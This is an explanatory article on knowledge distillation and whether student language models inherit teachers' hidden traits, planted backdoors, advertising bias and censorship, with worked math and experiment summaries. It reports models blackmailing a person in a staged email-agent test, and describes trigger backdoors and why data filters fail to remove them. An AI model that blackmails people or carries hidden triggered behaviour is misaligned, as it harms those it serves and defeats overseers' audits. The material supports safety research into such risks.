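# Do Distilled Models Inherit Hidden Traits and Backdoors from Their Teachers?

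## How distillation works and how inheritance is measured

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a cheaper model, since the student is usually smaller than the teacher and needs less training to reach a given level of ability than it would alone. The technique is older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, but it is now a routine step in building them.

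Distillation does not separate the behaviour a developer wants from the teacher's other behaviour. A teacher may have odd stylistic habits, an unexplained preference, a readiness to give harmful advice, or a planted backdoor that a secret string triggers. Which of these the student inherits depends on the form of distillation, the training text and how closely the two models are related. This matters for auditing the student, because a smaller model does not necessarily have fewer hidden traits.

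### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The models in *Ministral 3* (2026), a report from the French developer Mistral, choose among 131,000 tokens, so they compute 131,000 probabilities at every step, but the reader sees only the token drawn.

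The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Pretraining adjusts the weights on a vast body of general text until the model predicts the next token well, producing a base model. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Both compute a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from some target, and shift the weights slightly to lower it. Two models have the same base if they started from the same weights. Experimenters often arrange this by fine-tuning one copy of a model until it has some trait, then using it to teach another copy.

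### Three forms of distillation

Sequence distillation is the simplest form. The developer collects prompts, the teacher writes an answer to each, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the answers. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote:

$$\ell_{\text{seq}} = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> the answer so far, *y*<sub>t</sub> the next token and *p* the student's probability for it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same loss and differs only in where the text comes from. This method does not require the teacher's probabilities, so anyone who can read a model's answers can distil it, with or without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million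 exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts.

Logit distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities. Teacher and student process the same text, from a dataset or the teacher, and at each position the loss compares their distributions over the next token. The student therefore has a target for every token in the vocabulary, not just the one that appears next in the text. Developers often soften the distributions first by dividing the logits by a "temperature" above one, which makes the small probabilities larger and easier to learn from. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 2 and weighted this loss and the sequence loss equally. The vocabularies also have to match. In one of the paper's teacher-student pairs, the teacher had 64 output slots that the student lacked, so the researchers had to leave those out of the comparison.

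In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to the prompt. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, processes that answer and gives, at each position, the probabilities it would have assigned to the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then the student writes new answers and the process repeats. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses the example of a mathematical solution to explain the purpose. Once the student has taken a wrong step, the teacher's own solution no longer shows how to continue from there. The survey also cites an older result on imitation learning, which found that when a learner trains only on an expert's examples, its small errors can lead to a total error that, in the worst case, grows with the square of the task's length.

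| Form | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | Teacher | Text only | Negative log probability of the teacher's token |
| Logit distillation | Teacher or a dataset | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Forward Kullback–Leibler divergence |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities for the student's text | Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence |

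An experimenter can vary the source of the text and the choice of loss separately. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this by adding a fourth method to the three in the table. The fourth method uses the loss of on-policy distillation on fixed text from the teacher. Every student started from the same weights and received 9,600 training samples.

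### Two divergences and one sampled token

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it changes when they swap places, which is why there is a forward and a reverse version. With *q* for the teacher, *p* for the student and *v* running over the vocabulary:

$$\text{forward: } D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

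Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the student gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Then:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.80}+0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.15}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.05}=-0.0935+0.1277+0=0.0342$$

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.70}+0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.25}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.05}=0.1068-0.0766+0=0.0302$$

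The results are close because the models nearly agree. They differ more when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher produces fairly often. If the student gave A 0.94, B only 0.01 and C 0.05, the forward divergence would be 0.598 and the reverse 0.245. The forward version weights each token by the teacher's probability, so underestimating B adds a lot to the total. The reverse version weights each token by the student's probability, so B has little effect and most of the total comes from the excess probability on A. A student too small to match its teacher exactly will therefore tend to cover the teacher's whole range of outputs under the forward loss, and only part of it under the reverse loss.

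In sequence distillation, the student learns from a single token instead of the whole list. The teacher writes A seven times out of ten, and each time the update raises the student's probability for A, which is already too high. The updates lower it towards 0.70 only when averaged over many draws.

A variant of on-policy distillation that needs less compute has the same weakness. The student draws a token, and the teacher scores only that token. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a positive score means the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does. In the example, the score is −0.13 for A, +0.51 for B and 0 for C. Weighted by how often the student draws each token, the scores average −0.030, which is the reverse divergence with its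 sign changed, so the method is correct when averaged over many draws. But single scores are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.23, more than seven times the size of the average.

The score also doesn't show where the probability should go. If the student draws A, the score of −0.13 lowers A's probability. A different teacher with probabilities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25 would give the same score, although it prefers C to B. According to Song and Zheng, a negative score raises the logits of the tokens not drawn in proportion to the student's current probabilities, so B's logit would rise three times as much as C's under either teacher. The first teacher's full distribution shows, from a single position, that B's probability should rise by 0.10 and C's should stay the same. This difference could be important for unintended traits, since a trait may appear only as a small shift among tokens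 the teacher rarely produces.

### Where developers use it

Developers use all three forms to train current model families, sometimes in one pipeline. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes six smaller models that first learnt from text written by larger ones and then learnt through on-policy distillation from either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters (adjustable weights). DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, is the best-known teacher for plain sequence distillation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes two of its students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 of R1's answers without further reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers).

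Mistral's recipe uses distillation much earlier, during pretraining. Its developers cut the least important parts out of a 24-billion-parameter parent, trained the remaining 14 billion parameters to match the parent's probabilities using the forward divergence, and repeated the process to produce models with 8 billion and then 3 billion parameters. The models needed between 1 and 3 trillion training tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Each student begins as a reduced copy of its teacher, so the two are more closely related than models built by different companies could be. Fine-tuning uses distillation again, with the larger Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher.

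In 2026 several developers used distillation for a different purpose, merging models. The report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation then combined more than ten of these teachers into one student, entirely replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage used in the previous version. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse divergences from each teacher. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it is not a compressed model in the usual sense. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes merging twelve specialists into one model of 250 billion parameters.

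These reports differ in how many of the teacher's token probabilities they use to train the student. DeepSeek's and Solar's developers compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek's chose this because they found that scoring single tokens gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. *Motif 3* (2026), which merged seven specialists, had software for the full comparison but chose to use only the teacher's score for each token the student drew. "On-policy distillation" can refer to either method, so an auditor who wants to know what could have passed to the student should ask which one the developer used.

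A student need not be weaker or smaller than its teacher for distillation to work, and distillation from a strong teacher can fail. Wang and colleagues trained a base model of 1.7 billion parameters with four different teachers. The best student came from a teacher of the same size that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The student of the most capable teacher, which had 4 billion parameters, scored about 2% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Safety researchers also use same-size pairs. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave each teacher one student of equal size and one smaller student, so that they could distinguish a failure to transfer from a loss caused by compression.

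### Four things a student might inherit

A visible habit shows up in the teacher's ordinary answers, so anyone who reads the training text can find it. Google DeepMind researchers study one such habit in Gemini models, which is confusion about dates. They test for it by asking the models to summarize documents from 2026.

A hidden trait is a lasting tendency that the training text does not show. In an experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, the teacher had a favourite animal, and the student acquired the same preference from training on lists of numbers. This effect is called subliminal learning.

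A misaligned tendency is a readiness to cause or accept harm that the developer did not intend, such as blackmailing someone in a staged test. The harm distinguishes it from other traits, and the tendency may or may not be visible in the training text.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Sumit and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained the string "tq" and to answer all others normally. Ordinary test questions would not reveal this backdoor because they do not contain "tq".

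The categories overlap (a backdoor can trigger harmful behaviour, for example), but they need different measurements. For a habit, trait or tendency, a researcher can compare how often it appears in the student and in another model. A backdoor is a difference in how a model behaves on two kinds of input, so one frequency cannot describe it.

### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. Fu and colleagues subtract the false trigger rate from the attack success rate to get what they call the conditional gap. Their test prompts come in pairs that differ as little as possible. In one pair, someone has left a short article on a table, and the model must then choose an animal for a community project. The article is about an orchid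 in one prompt and a flower in the other. "Orchid" is the trigger, and the backdoored choice is the owl.

A high success rate with a low false trigger rate looks like proof of a precise backdoor. It need not be, if the clean inputs contain nothing unusual at all. A model might react to any odd string, and it would still pass both tests. Sumit and colleagues therefore also try six wrong strings of the same length as the trigger (zx, qv, vk, jx, wz and zq) and define selectivity as

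$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where *A* is the attack success rate and *C*<sub>j</sub> is the rate at which the *j*th wrong string produces the same behaviour. They put each of 120 instructions to a model in eight versions, with the trigger, with each wrong string and with no added string, and sampled eight answers to each version. That makes 7,680 answers per model.

The measures diverged widely for some of their teachers. One group, built on Qwen models and trained with the trigger at random places in the prompt, refused on 96% of triggered inputs and 51% of inputs with a wrong string, a selectivity of 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. A second group was trained with the trigger always at the end. Its attack success rate of 99.5% and false trigger rate of 0.3% were almost perfect, but its selectivity was only 0.005 because it also refused on 99% of inputs with a wrong string. These teachers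 had learnt to refuse whenever two stray letters followed the instruction.

Selectivity can also mislead when reported alone. A model that refuses on 10% of triggered inputs and 10% of wrong strings scores zero, and so does a model that refuses on 99% of both, though the first has hardly any backdoor and the second has a very broad one. Evaluations therefore need to report both rates alongside the difference.

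Rates from different studies are also hard to compare because the studies count different things. Sumit and colleagues count an answer only if it begins with the exact refusal sentence from the teacher's training, so a paraphrased refusal counts as a failure. Mansurov and colleagues ask another language model, GPT-4o mini, whether each answer is a refusal, which catches paraphrases but can also include refusals unrelated to the backdoor. Fu and colleagues, whose main backdoor makes the model give harmful help, have Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether the answer would actually help someone cause harm.

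### Two controls for a claim of inheritance

Distillation changes a model in many ways at once, and some of those changes would happen with any teacher. A student that starts behaving like its teacher after distillation has therefore not necessarily inherited the behaviour. Testing for inheritance requires a clean-teacher control, which is a second student distilled in the same way from a teacher without the trait. Only the difference between the two students counts as inheritance. In the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, Nature Asia reports, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite.

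Correcting for the effect of a clean teacher can greatly reduce or increase the measured inheritance. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and then trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on number sequences that this teacher wrote. The student's score rose from 26.26% to 29.80%, a gain of 3.54 points. A student of a clean teacher gained 2.02 points, so more than half of the apparent inheritance did not come from the GPQA questions. The remaining 1.52 points amount to three of the test's 198 items, too few to support a firm conclusion. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the clean teacher's number sequences lowered the student's score by 2.56 points, while those of a teacher trained on ARC questions raised it by 6.31. The effect of training the teacher on ARC questions was therefore 8.87 points, more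 than a comparison with the untrained student would have shown.

The control works only if both students have the same starting weights, prompts, filtering and amount of training. The teachers should also be alike apart from the trait, which is harder to arrange. A teacher with extra fine-tuning may differ from an untouched one in style or general ability, and the student may learn those differences too. The cleanest design is to give the control teacher an equal amount of harmless fine-tuning.

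Backdoors raise a further problem when the distillation prompts contain the trigger. The backdoored teacher answers those prompts with the backdoor behaviour, and the student trains on those answers. A clean teacher would have answered the prompts normally, so the two teachers' students will differ, and the first control will correctly show that the teacher made a difference. But it cannot show whether the teacher passed on something of its own or only labelled some prompts with a refusal, which any person could have done by hand.

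To test whether a backdoor came from the teacher, researchers can train a no-teacher control, a student that sees the same prompts but learns from answers the teacher did not write. Sumit and colleagues used 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger. For their no-teacher students, they paired the 2,850 clean prompts with human-written answers and the other 150 with the fixed refusal. If such a student refuses on the trigger as reliably as the distilled one, the 150 examples are enough to explain the backdoor. In some model families, the no-teacher students were nearly as reliable. The team also trained students on the teacher's text without its probabilities, in effect by sequence distillation, to separate the influence of the answers from the added influence of the probabilities.

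This scheme is harder to apply to on-policy distillation because the data contain prompts but no answers, so Fu and colleagues changed the teacher's probabilities instead. For each pair of prompts, one with the trigger and one without, they averaged the teacher's log probabilities and used the average as the target for both. The student still writes its own text and learns from the teacher, but the target no longer depends on the trigger. If the backdoor then fails to form, the difference in the teacher's probabilities must have transmitted it.

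## Habits and biases copied from a teacher's ordinary answers

A student trained by sequence distillation picks up its teacher's style along with the content of the answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) measured this in students built on eight open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It selected ten characteristic sentence patterns for each candidate teacher and measured how strongly the students' new answers reproduced them. Students mostly reproduced their own teacher's patterns. The comparison students had the same base models but two other teachers, so the base models cannot explain the difference. Copied formatting cannot fully explain it either, because the patterns remained after the study removed markers such as the tags around a model's reasoning.

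Students also copy ways of reasoning. According to *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 often switches to another idea before following the current one very far, and students fine-tuned on its solutions do the same. Removing the 10% of solutions that switched ideas most raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points in one set of runs and 1.6 in another. Removing 20% raised it by only 1.0 and 0.2. Accuracy measures the habit only indirectly, but the result suggests that filtering can help a little when a habit is easy to see in the text.

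Filtering worked much worse on the Gemini traits mentioned earlier. Students also picked up these traits from ordinary answers, but deleting the most relevant answers barely reduced them.

### Three Gemini traits and a swap of answers

In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why filtering fine-tuning data often fails to remove unwanted behaviour. They studied three traits that Gemini has after fine-tuning and other models lack, and used a separate model to grade the answers in each test.

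The score for the first trait, the date confusion described earlier, is the share of 800 summary requests on which Gemini doubts, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year is 2026. The blackmail test is a modified version of a contrived scenario from Anthropic. The model works as a company's email agent and comes across evidence of an affair, which it could use as leverage. For negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong and had the grader rate the intensity of the model's distress from 0 to 10.

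Each trait could come from the base model, the fine-tuning prompts or the fine-tuning answers. To separate these, the team compared the training pipeline of Gemini 3 Flash, which has all three traits, with that of Olmo 3, an open model that has none of them after fine-tuning. The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and paired the same prompts with four sets of answers. The first set was the original Olmo data, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote one each. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

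The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers doubted the date and blackmailed. The student trained on the original Olmo data did little of either, although it had the same base model and saw the same prompts, so the difference must have come from the answers. The scores of the students trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers also moved toward their own teachers' scores, which supports this conclusion.

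However, the students scored consistently lower than their teachers on date confusion and higher on blackmail. A developer therefore can't treat the teacher's score as an upper limit for the student's.

### Replacing answers works better than deleting them

The team next tried to find which of Gemini's answers were responsible, starting with random mixes of Gemini and Olmo answers in different proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini answers seemed enough to produce blackmail.

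The researchers then guessed at categories that might matter. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and in 540 at least one involved role play. For most categories they ran four experiments, either replacing the answers in that category or deleting the prompts, with the rest of the data coming from Gemini or from Olmo. The results for dates were:

| 734 prompts with date mentions | Other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion in the student |
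|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Present |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini answers | Present, almost as before |
| Deleted | Olmo answers | Absent |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 role-play prompts. In both cases, Gemini's answers to 5–10% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait. Replacing those answers removed it, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

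These results are compatible because replacement and deletion teach the student different things. Deleting the date prompts leaves the student with no examples of handling dates, so its behaviour on dates depends on what it learnt from the other 9,266 Gemini answers. Replacing the answers gives it 734 examples of a model handling dates without the unwanted doubt. Replacement is the stronger intervention, and its success does not mean that the trait came only from those prompts. Google DeepMind interprets date confusion as a behaviour that comes most strongly from answers about dates but also fits Gemini's other answers well enough to return when the date answers are removed.

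Blackmail was easier to transfer. Almost every category the team tried affected it, including a category with only 89 prompts. These were requests from WildGuardMix, a safety-testing collection, that had been refused by Gemini or in the Olmo data. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest increased blackmail, although the 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data. Blackmail scores had already been noisy in the random mixtures, so the result for any one small category is less certain than the overall pattern.

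The team attributes the role-play result to Gemini's tendency to play along with scenarios, since the blackmail test is a scenario that lends itself to a dramatic response. If so, the student inherited a general tendency to role-play, and blackmail was one consequence. A filter that searched the data for blackmail would then miss this tendency.

### Seven candidate explanations

The researchers had started with seven explanations for why filtering fails. Their experiments weaken several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

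| Explanation | How the trait would survive filtering | Status after the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalization | The filter misses mild examples, and the student generalizes from them to stronger forms | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Data unrelated to the trait carries it between models with the same starting weights | Weakened, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights |
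| Persona from pretraining | Fine-tuning identifies the model as Gemini, and it then behaves as its pretraining text describes Gemini | Weakened in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers still suggest a kind of assistant that would have the trait | Still possible |
| Underspecification | The prompts don't cover the tested situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
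| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause odd generalization even when the answers are good | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
| Fixed in pretraining | The trait would appear after any fine-tuning | Contradicted for date confusion and blackmail, because Olmo's answers removed them |

Simple generalization and a persona learnt in fine-tuning are hard to tell apart. The team takes the smooth increase in date confusion as mild evidence for a persona, since each added Gemini answer would shift the student a little further towards Gemini's character. But mild examples scattered through the data would also produce a smooth increase. Deciding between the two explanations would require finding those examples or showing that there were none.

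A related project on Olmo 3 suggests that a trait that survives filtering may not come from the filtered data at all. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on about 25,000 examples and studied habits such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to rank the examples by their likely influence on each habit, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Training only on coding problems, which have little to do with feelings, also brought out the habits.

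The best ranking method worked well in a test where the researchers had mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. It found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it selected eliminated the resulting misbehaviour. Filtering also worked on refusal, but not on the other habits. The researchers tentatively suggest that it failed on those because Olmo had already seen many assistant-like conversations before fine-tuning, and almost any further data of that kind would bring out the character it had learnt from them. This can't explain the main Gemini results, where the same base model lost date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from a different source. But it shows why a failed filter alone is poor evidence that a model inherited a habit from its teacher.

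### Negative emotion and models too weak to misbehave

Negative emotion behaved differently from the other two traits. It fell when the Gemini base model was trained on Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's, and the choice of teacher to answer those prompts made little difference. The trait therefore seems to depend on something specific to Gemini's fine-tuning prompts. They may fail to show the model how to respond to repeated criticism, or some may provoke frustrated answers that the student copies. Google DeepMind did not determine which explanation is correct. The base model also matters, because the Olmo base scored significantly lower on negative emotion than the Gemini base after training on the same Olmo data.

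The blackmail scores have a separate complication, which is that a model can only blackmail someone if it notices the opportunity. If blackmail never happens by accident, its rate is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{notices})$$

A model that detects the opportunity in 2% of runs and takes it in 90% of those scores 1.8%. So does a model that detects it in 90% of runs and takes it in 2% of those. The second model behaves much better, and the first might become dangerous if further training made it more capable.

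The team distinguished these cases by having a grader check whether each model's written reasoning recognized the chance to blackmail. The fine-tuned Olmo model's almost never did, so its clean score is weak evidence of what it would do if it understood the situation. The result for the Gemini base trained on Olmo's answers is more informative. This model recognized the opportunity slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but was the least likely to blackmail when it recognized it, so its lower score reflects a change in behaviour as well as a small loss of recognition. The same check would be useful whenever a smaller student scores better than its teacher on a test that requires planning.

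### The same effect in open models

Gemini's weights and fine-tuning data are private, but a follow-up found similar effects in models that anyone can download. It used 20,000 prompts from the same kind of Olmo data and paired each student with a teacher from a different developer. Subliminal learning rarely occurs between models with different bases, so it is an unlikely explanation.

In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of a version of the scenario that gave the model a conflicting goal. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been through chat training. It blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (4.7%) before training on Gemma's answers and in 116 of 450 (25.8%) afterward, with rates between 21% and 31% across three training runs. Of the training prompts, 844 appeared to involve role play. Deleting these prompts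 left the rate at 26.2%, but keeping them and replacing Gemma's answers with Qwen3.5-9B's reduced it to 8.7%. Qwen itself blackmailed in 2% of runs.

Two smaller students rarely blackmailed. Qwen3.5-9B-Base stayed between 0% and 1% after training on Gemma's answers. In one transcript, it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and sent a single warning about company strategy. Llama 3.2 3B reached at most 3%, but 28 of 60 answers degenerated into gibberish or stray formatting. According to the follow-up, this suggests that the model was too small to carry out the scenario, not that it declined to.

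Qwen3.5-9B-Base inherited negative emotion from Gemma 3 27B, one of the most easily distressed models on this test. The student's distress was milder, with most of its negative answers scoring between 1 and 4 out of 10. A control student trained on answers from a clean teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, scored lower. After filtering removed 1,011 answers with any detectable negative emotion, the student still averaged 0.68. Using the combined judgments of several graders to remove 1,988 answers only reduced the average to 0.63.

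This seems to conflict with the Gemini experiment, where changing the teacher had little effect on negative emotion. The follow-up used a different base model and a teacher chosen for being unusually negative, and it turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Any of these differences might explain the result. Whether a trait transfers evidently depends on the teacher and student as well as the trait.

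The follow-up also tested whether a student acts like Gemma because it comes to identify as Gemma. It removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or several related names, then trained a new student on the rest. This student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but was just as negative.

Filtering failed most clearly with Chinese political censorship. On questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the treatment of the Uyghurs, the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in the test. The student, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterward. A classifier had removed every answer it judged sensitive in China before the training, but it found only four among 20,000.

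Adding 660 prompts about China raised the student's rate to 48% when Qwen answered them, but lowered it to about 5%, close to the rates of honest models, when Gemma 3 27B did. As in the blackmail experiments, a small number of good answers on the relevant subject worked where deletion had failed. Which of the original answers passed on the censorship to the student is still unclear. Later work suggests that answers about politics in general may be partly responsible, in which case the filter defined the subject too narrowly.

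### Which training stage produces the traits

Production models such as Gemini go through reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Traits inherited through SFT would matter less if reinforcement learning later changed them. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* tested this by fine-tuning the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data alone and comparing them with the production models. The tests included benchmarks for ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating on a programming task, as well as 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users.

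The SFT-only models and the production models behaved very similarly across these tests, so most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour seems to be in place before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families or for future versions of Gemini. The comparison also doesn't separate pretraining from SFT, so it cannot show how much each contributes. One reader of the post objected that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, and that the tests might miss the traits it does change.

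Even if the finding holds, some traits could still originate in reinforcement learning. A teacher might acquire a behaviour that way and then pass it to the next generation of models through its answers. The researchers who ran the filtering experiments point out that this could be useful, because a desirable behaviour is easier to transfer to later models once a teacher has it.

### A bias planted in the teacher

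The path of Gemini's traits is hard to trace because their origin is uncertain. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting a commercial bias themselves. They trained a teacher to insert advertisements for Gibble, a fictitious company, into otherwise normal answers. The advertisements appeared without a trigger phrase, so this was not a backdoor.

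The teacher was Gemma 2 9B. Its 10,000 training examples included either 50 advertisements spread over many tasks, to create a broad bias, or 25 for a single task, summarizing product reviews, to create a narrow one. The student, Gemma 2 2B, then learnt from the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts. The researchers measured how often each model advertised Gibble, and repeated the experiment with other pairs of models:

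| Teacher and student | Broad bias, student's training tasks | Broad bias, unseen tasks | Narrow bias, target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B | 69.2% → 73.6% | 5.6% → 33.4% | 69.4% → 76.9% |
| Qwen2 14B to Qwen2 7B | 63.2% → 74.2% | 1.6% → 38.0% | 93.2% → 95.6% |
| Qwen2 14B to Gemma 2 2B | 63.2% → 69.4% | 1.6% → 46.8% | 93.2% → 97.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B to Qwen2 7B | 70.8% → 79.4% | 4.4% → 44.8% | 55.6% → 74.6% |

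In the main experiment, clean teachers and their students never mentioned Gibble, so the student's advertising must have come from the biased teacher. The teacher and student did not need to be related models for the bias to transfer. The narrow bias rarely spread to other tasks, where at most 0.2% of answers contained advertisements.

Every student advertised more than its teacher. Some of the differences are weak evidence on their own, such as the increase from 69.4% to 76.9%, where the two figures varied by about 10 and 7 points over three runs. But the increase appeared in every pair, and Chaudhari and colleagues also found it with five other biases. For example, the rate of setting children's poems in the United States without being asked rose from 76% in the teacher to 89% in the student, and the rate of importing an unverified code library rose from 58% to 77%.

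The large increase on unseen tasks may simply be because advertisements made up far more of the student's training data than the teacher's. They made up 0.5% of the teacher's data. If the teacher advertised in the distillation data as often as it did in testing, about 69% of the student's 5,000 examples contained an advertisement, or roughly 3,460. That would have trained the student much more strongly to mention Gibble in answers of any kind. A no-teacher control with the same number of human-written advertisements would show whether the advertisements alone explain the increase or distillation adds to it.

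Logit distillation increased the student's rate by up to 4 points over sequence distillation. This is a small gain compared with what the text alone transferred, perhaps because the text already contained so many advertisements.

### Social bias that nobody planted

Biases that nobody planted are harder to trace to a teacher. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from strong reasoning teachers with matched models that had ordinary instruction training. With neutral prompts, 10.50% of the distilled models' answers were stereotyped, against 4.91% for the baselines. But the baselines were not distilled from an unbiased teacher, so the increase might have come from learning to reason at length rather than from a bias in the teachers. The study also found that reinforcement learning, which has no teacher to copy, raised stereotyping more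 than any other type of training it tested, and this supports that caution.

Some evidence that distillation can amplify a teacher's biases comes from work on shortcuts, which are features that often accompany the right answer in training data without being the reason for it. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) distilled teachers that had been trained to rely less on shortcuts. The students largely agreed with their teachers on familiar kinds of data but often diverged on unfamiliar ones. When a teacher kept some of its bias, the student could rely on the shortcut more than the teacher did. Using a larger teacher did not consistently help.

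Rath (2026) made the most careful measurements in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. When a question gives too little information to choose a person, the right answer is "unknown". Rath compared each student with its own untrained version and with a control trained on human-written answers instead of a teacher's. He also ran the untrained models twice with different random seeds to see how much their answers varied by chance.

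When one small model, OLMo-2-1B, answered the questions again without any training in between, it gave a stereotyped answer in 27% of the cases where it had previously chosen "unknown". A study that compared only one run before distillation with one run after would have counted all of these changes as damage from distillation.

Rath then looked at cases where distillation had introduced a stereotyped answer and checked how the teacher had answered the same question. Across ten pairs of models, the teacher had given the same stereotyped answer in 5% to 44% of these cases and had answered "unknown" far more often. With Gemma 2 9B as the teacher and SmolLM2-1.7B as the student, the teacher had declined to choose a person in 94% of the cases and shared the stereotype in only 5%. Removing every stereotype from the teacher would therefore have left most of these new answers in place. The distillation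 prompts were everyday instructions that gave the teacher very little occasion to decline, so the student saw almost no examples of it declining.

Much of the change also happens without a teacher, when the control models are trained on human-written answers. In the Gemma 2 2B family, where the untrained model reliably chose "unknown", this control training changed between 3.0% and 6.4% of those choices to stereotyped answers, after subtracting chance variation. Distillation changed between 5.8% and 8.0%, and changed more than the control in every matched training run, so the teacher added only a few percentage points. Almost as many "unknown" answers changed to the opposite of the stereotype, so the students became more likely to guess as well as more stereotyped. In the OLMo-2-1B family, distillation and the control did not differ consistently.

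Overall bias scores can hide all of this. Distillation from Gemma 2 9B cut SmolLM2's stereotyped answers from 50% to 22% on questions with too little information to answer. But the student also chose "unknown" far more often, even on questions that did have an answer, and its accuracy on a set of those fell from 55% to 36%. Among its answers on that set that named a person, the stereotyped share fell only from 44.5% to 39.9%. When Rath removed the answer options and let students of two different teachers write freely, the stereotyped share of answers that named a person changed by no more than two percentage points with either teacher.

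## Traits passed on through unrelated data

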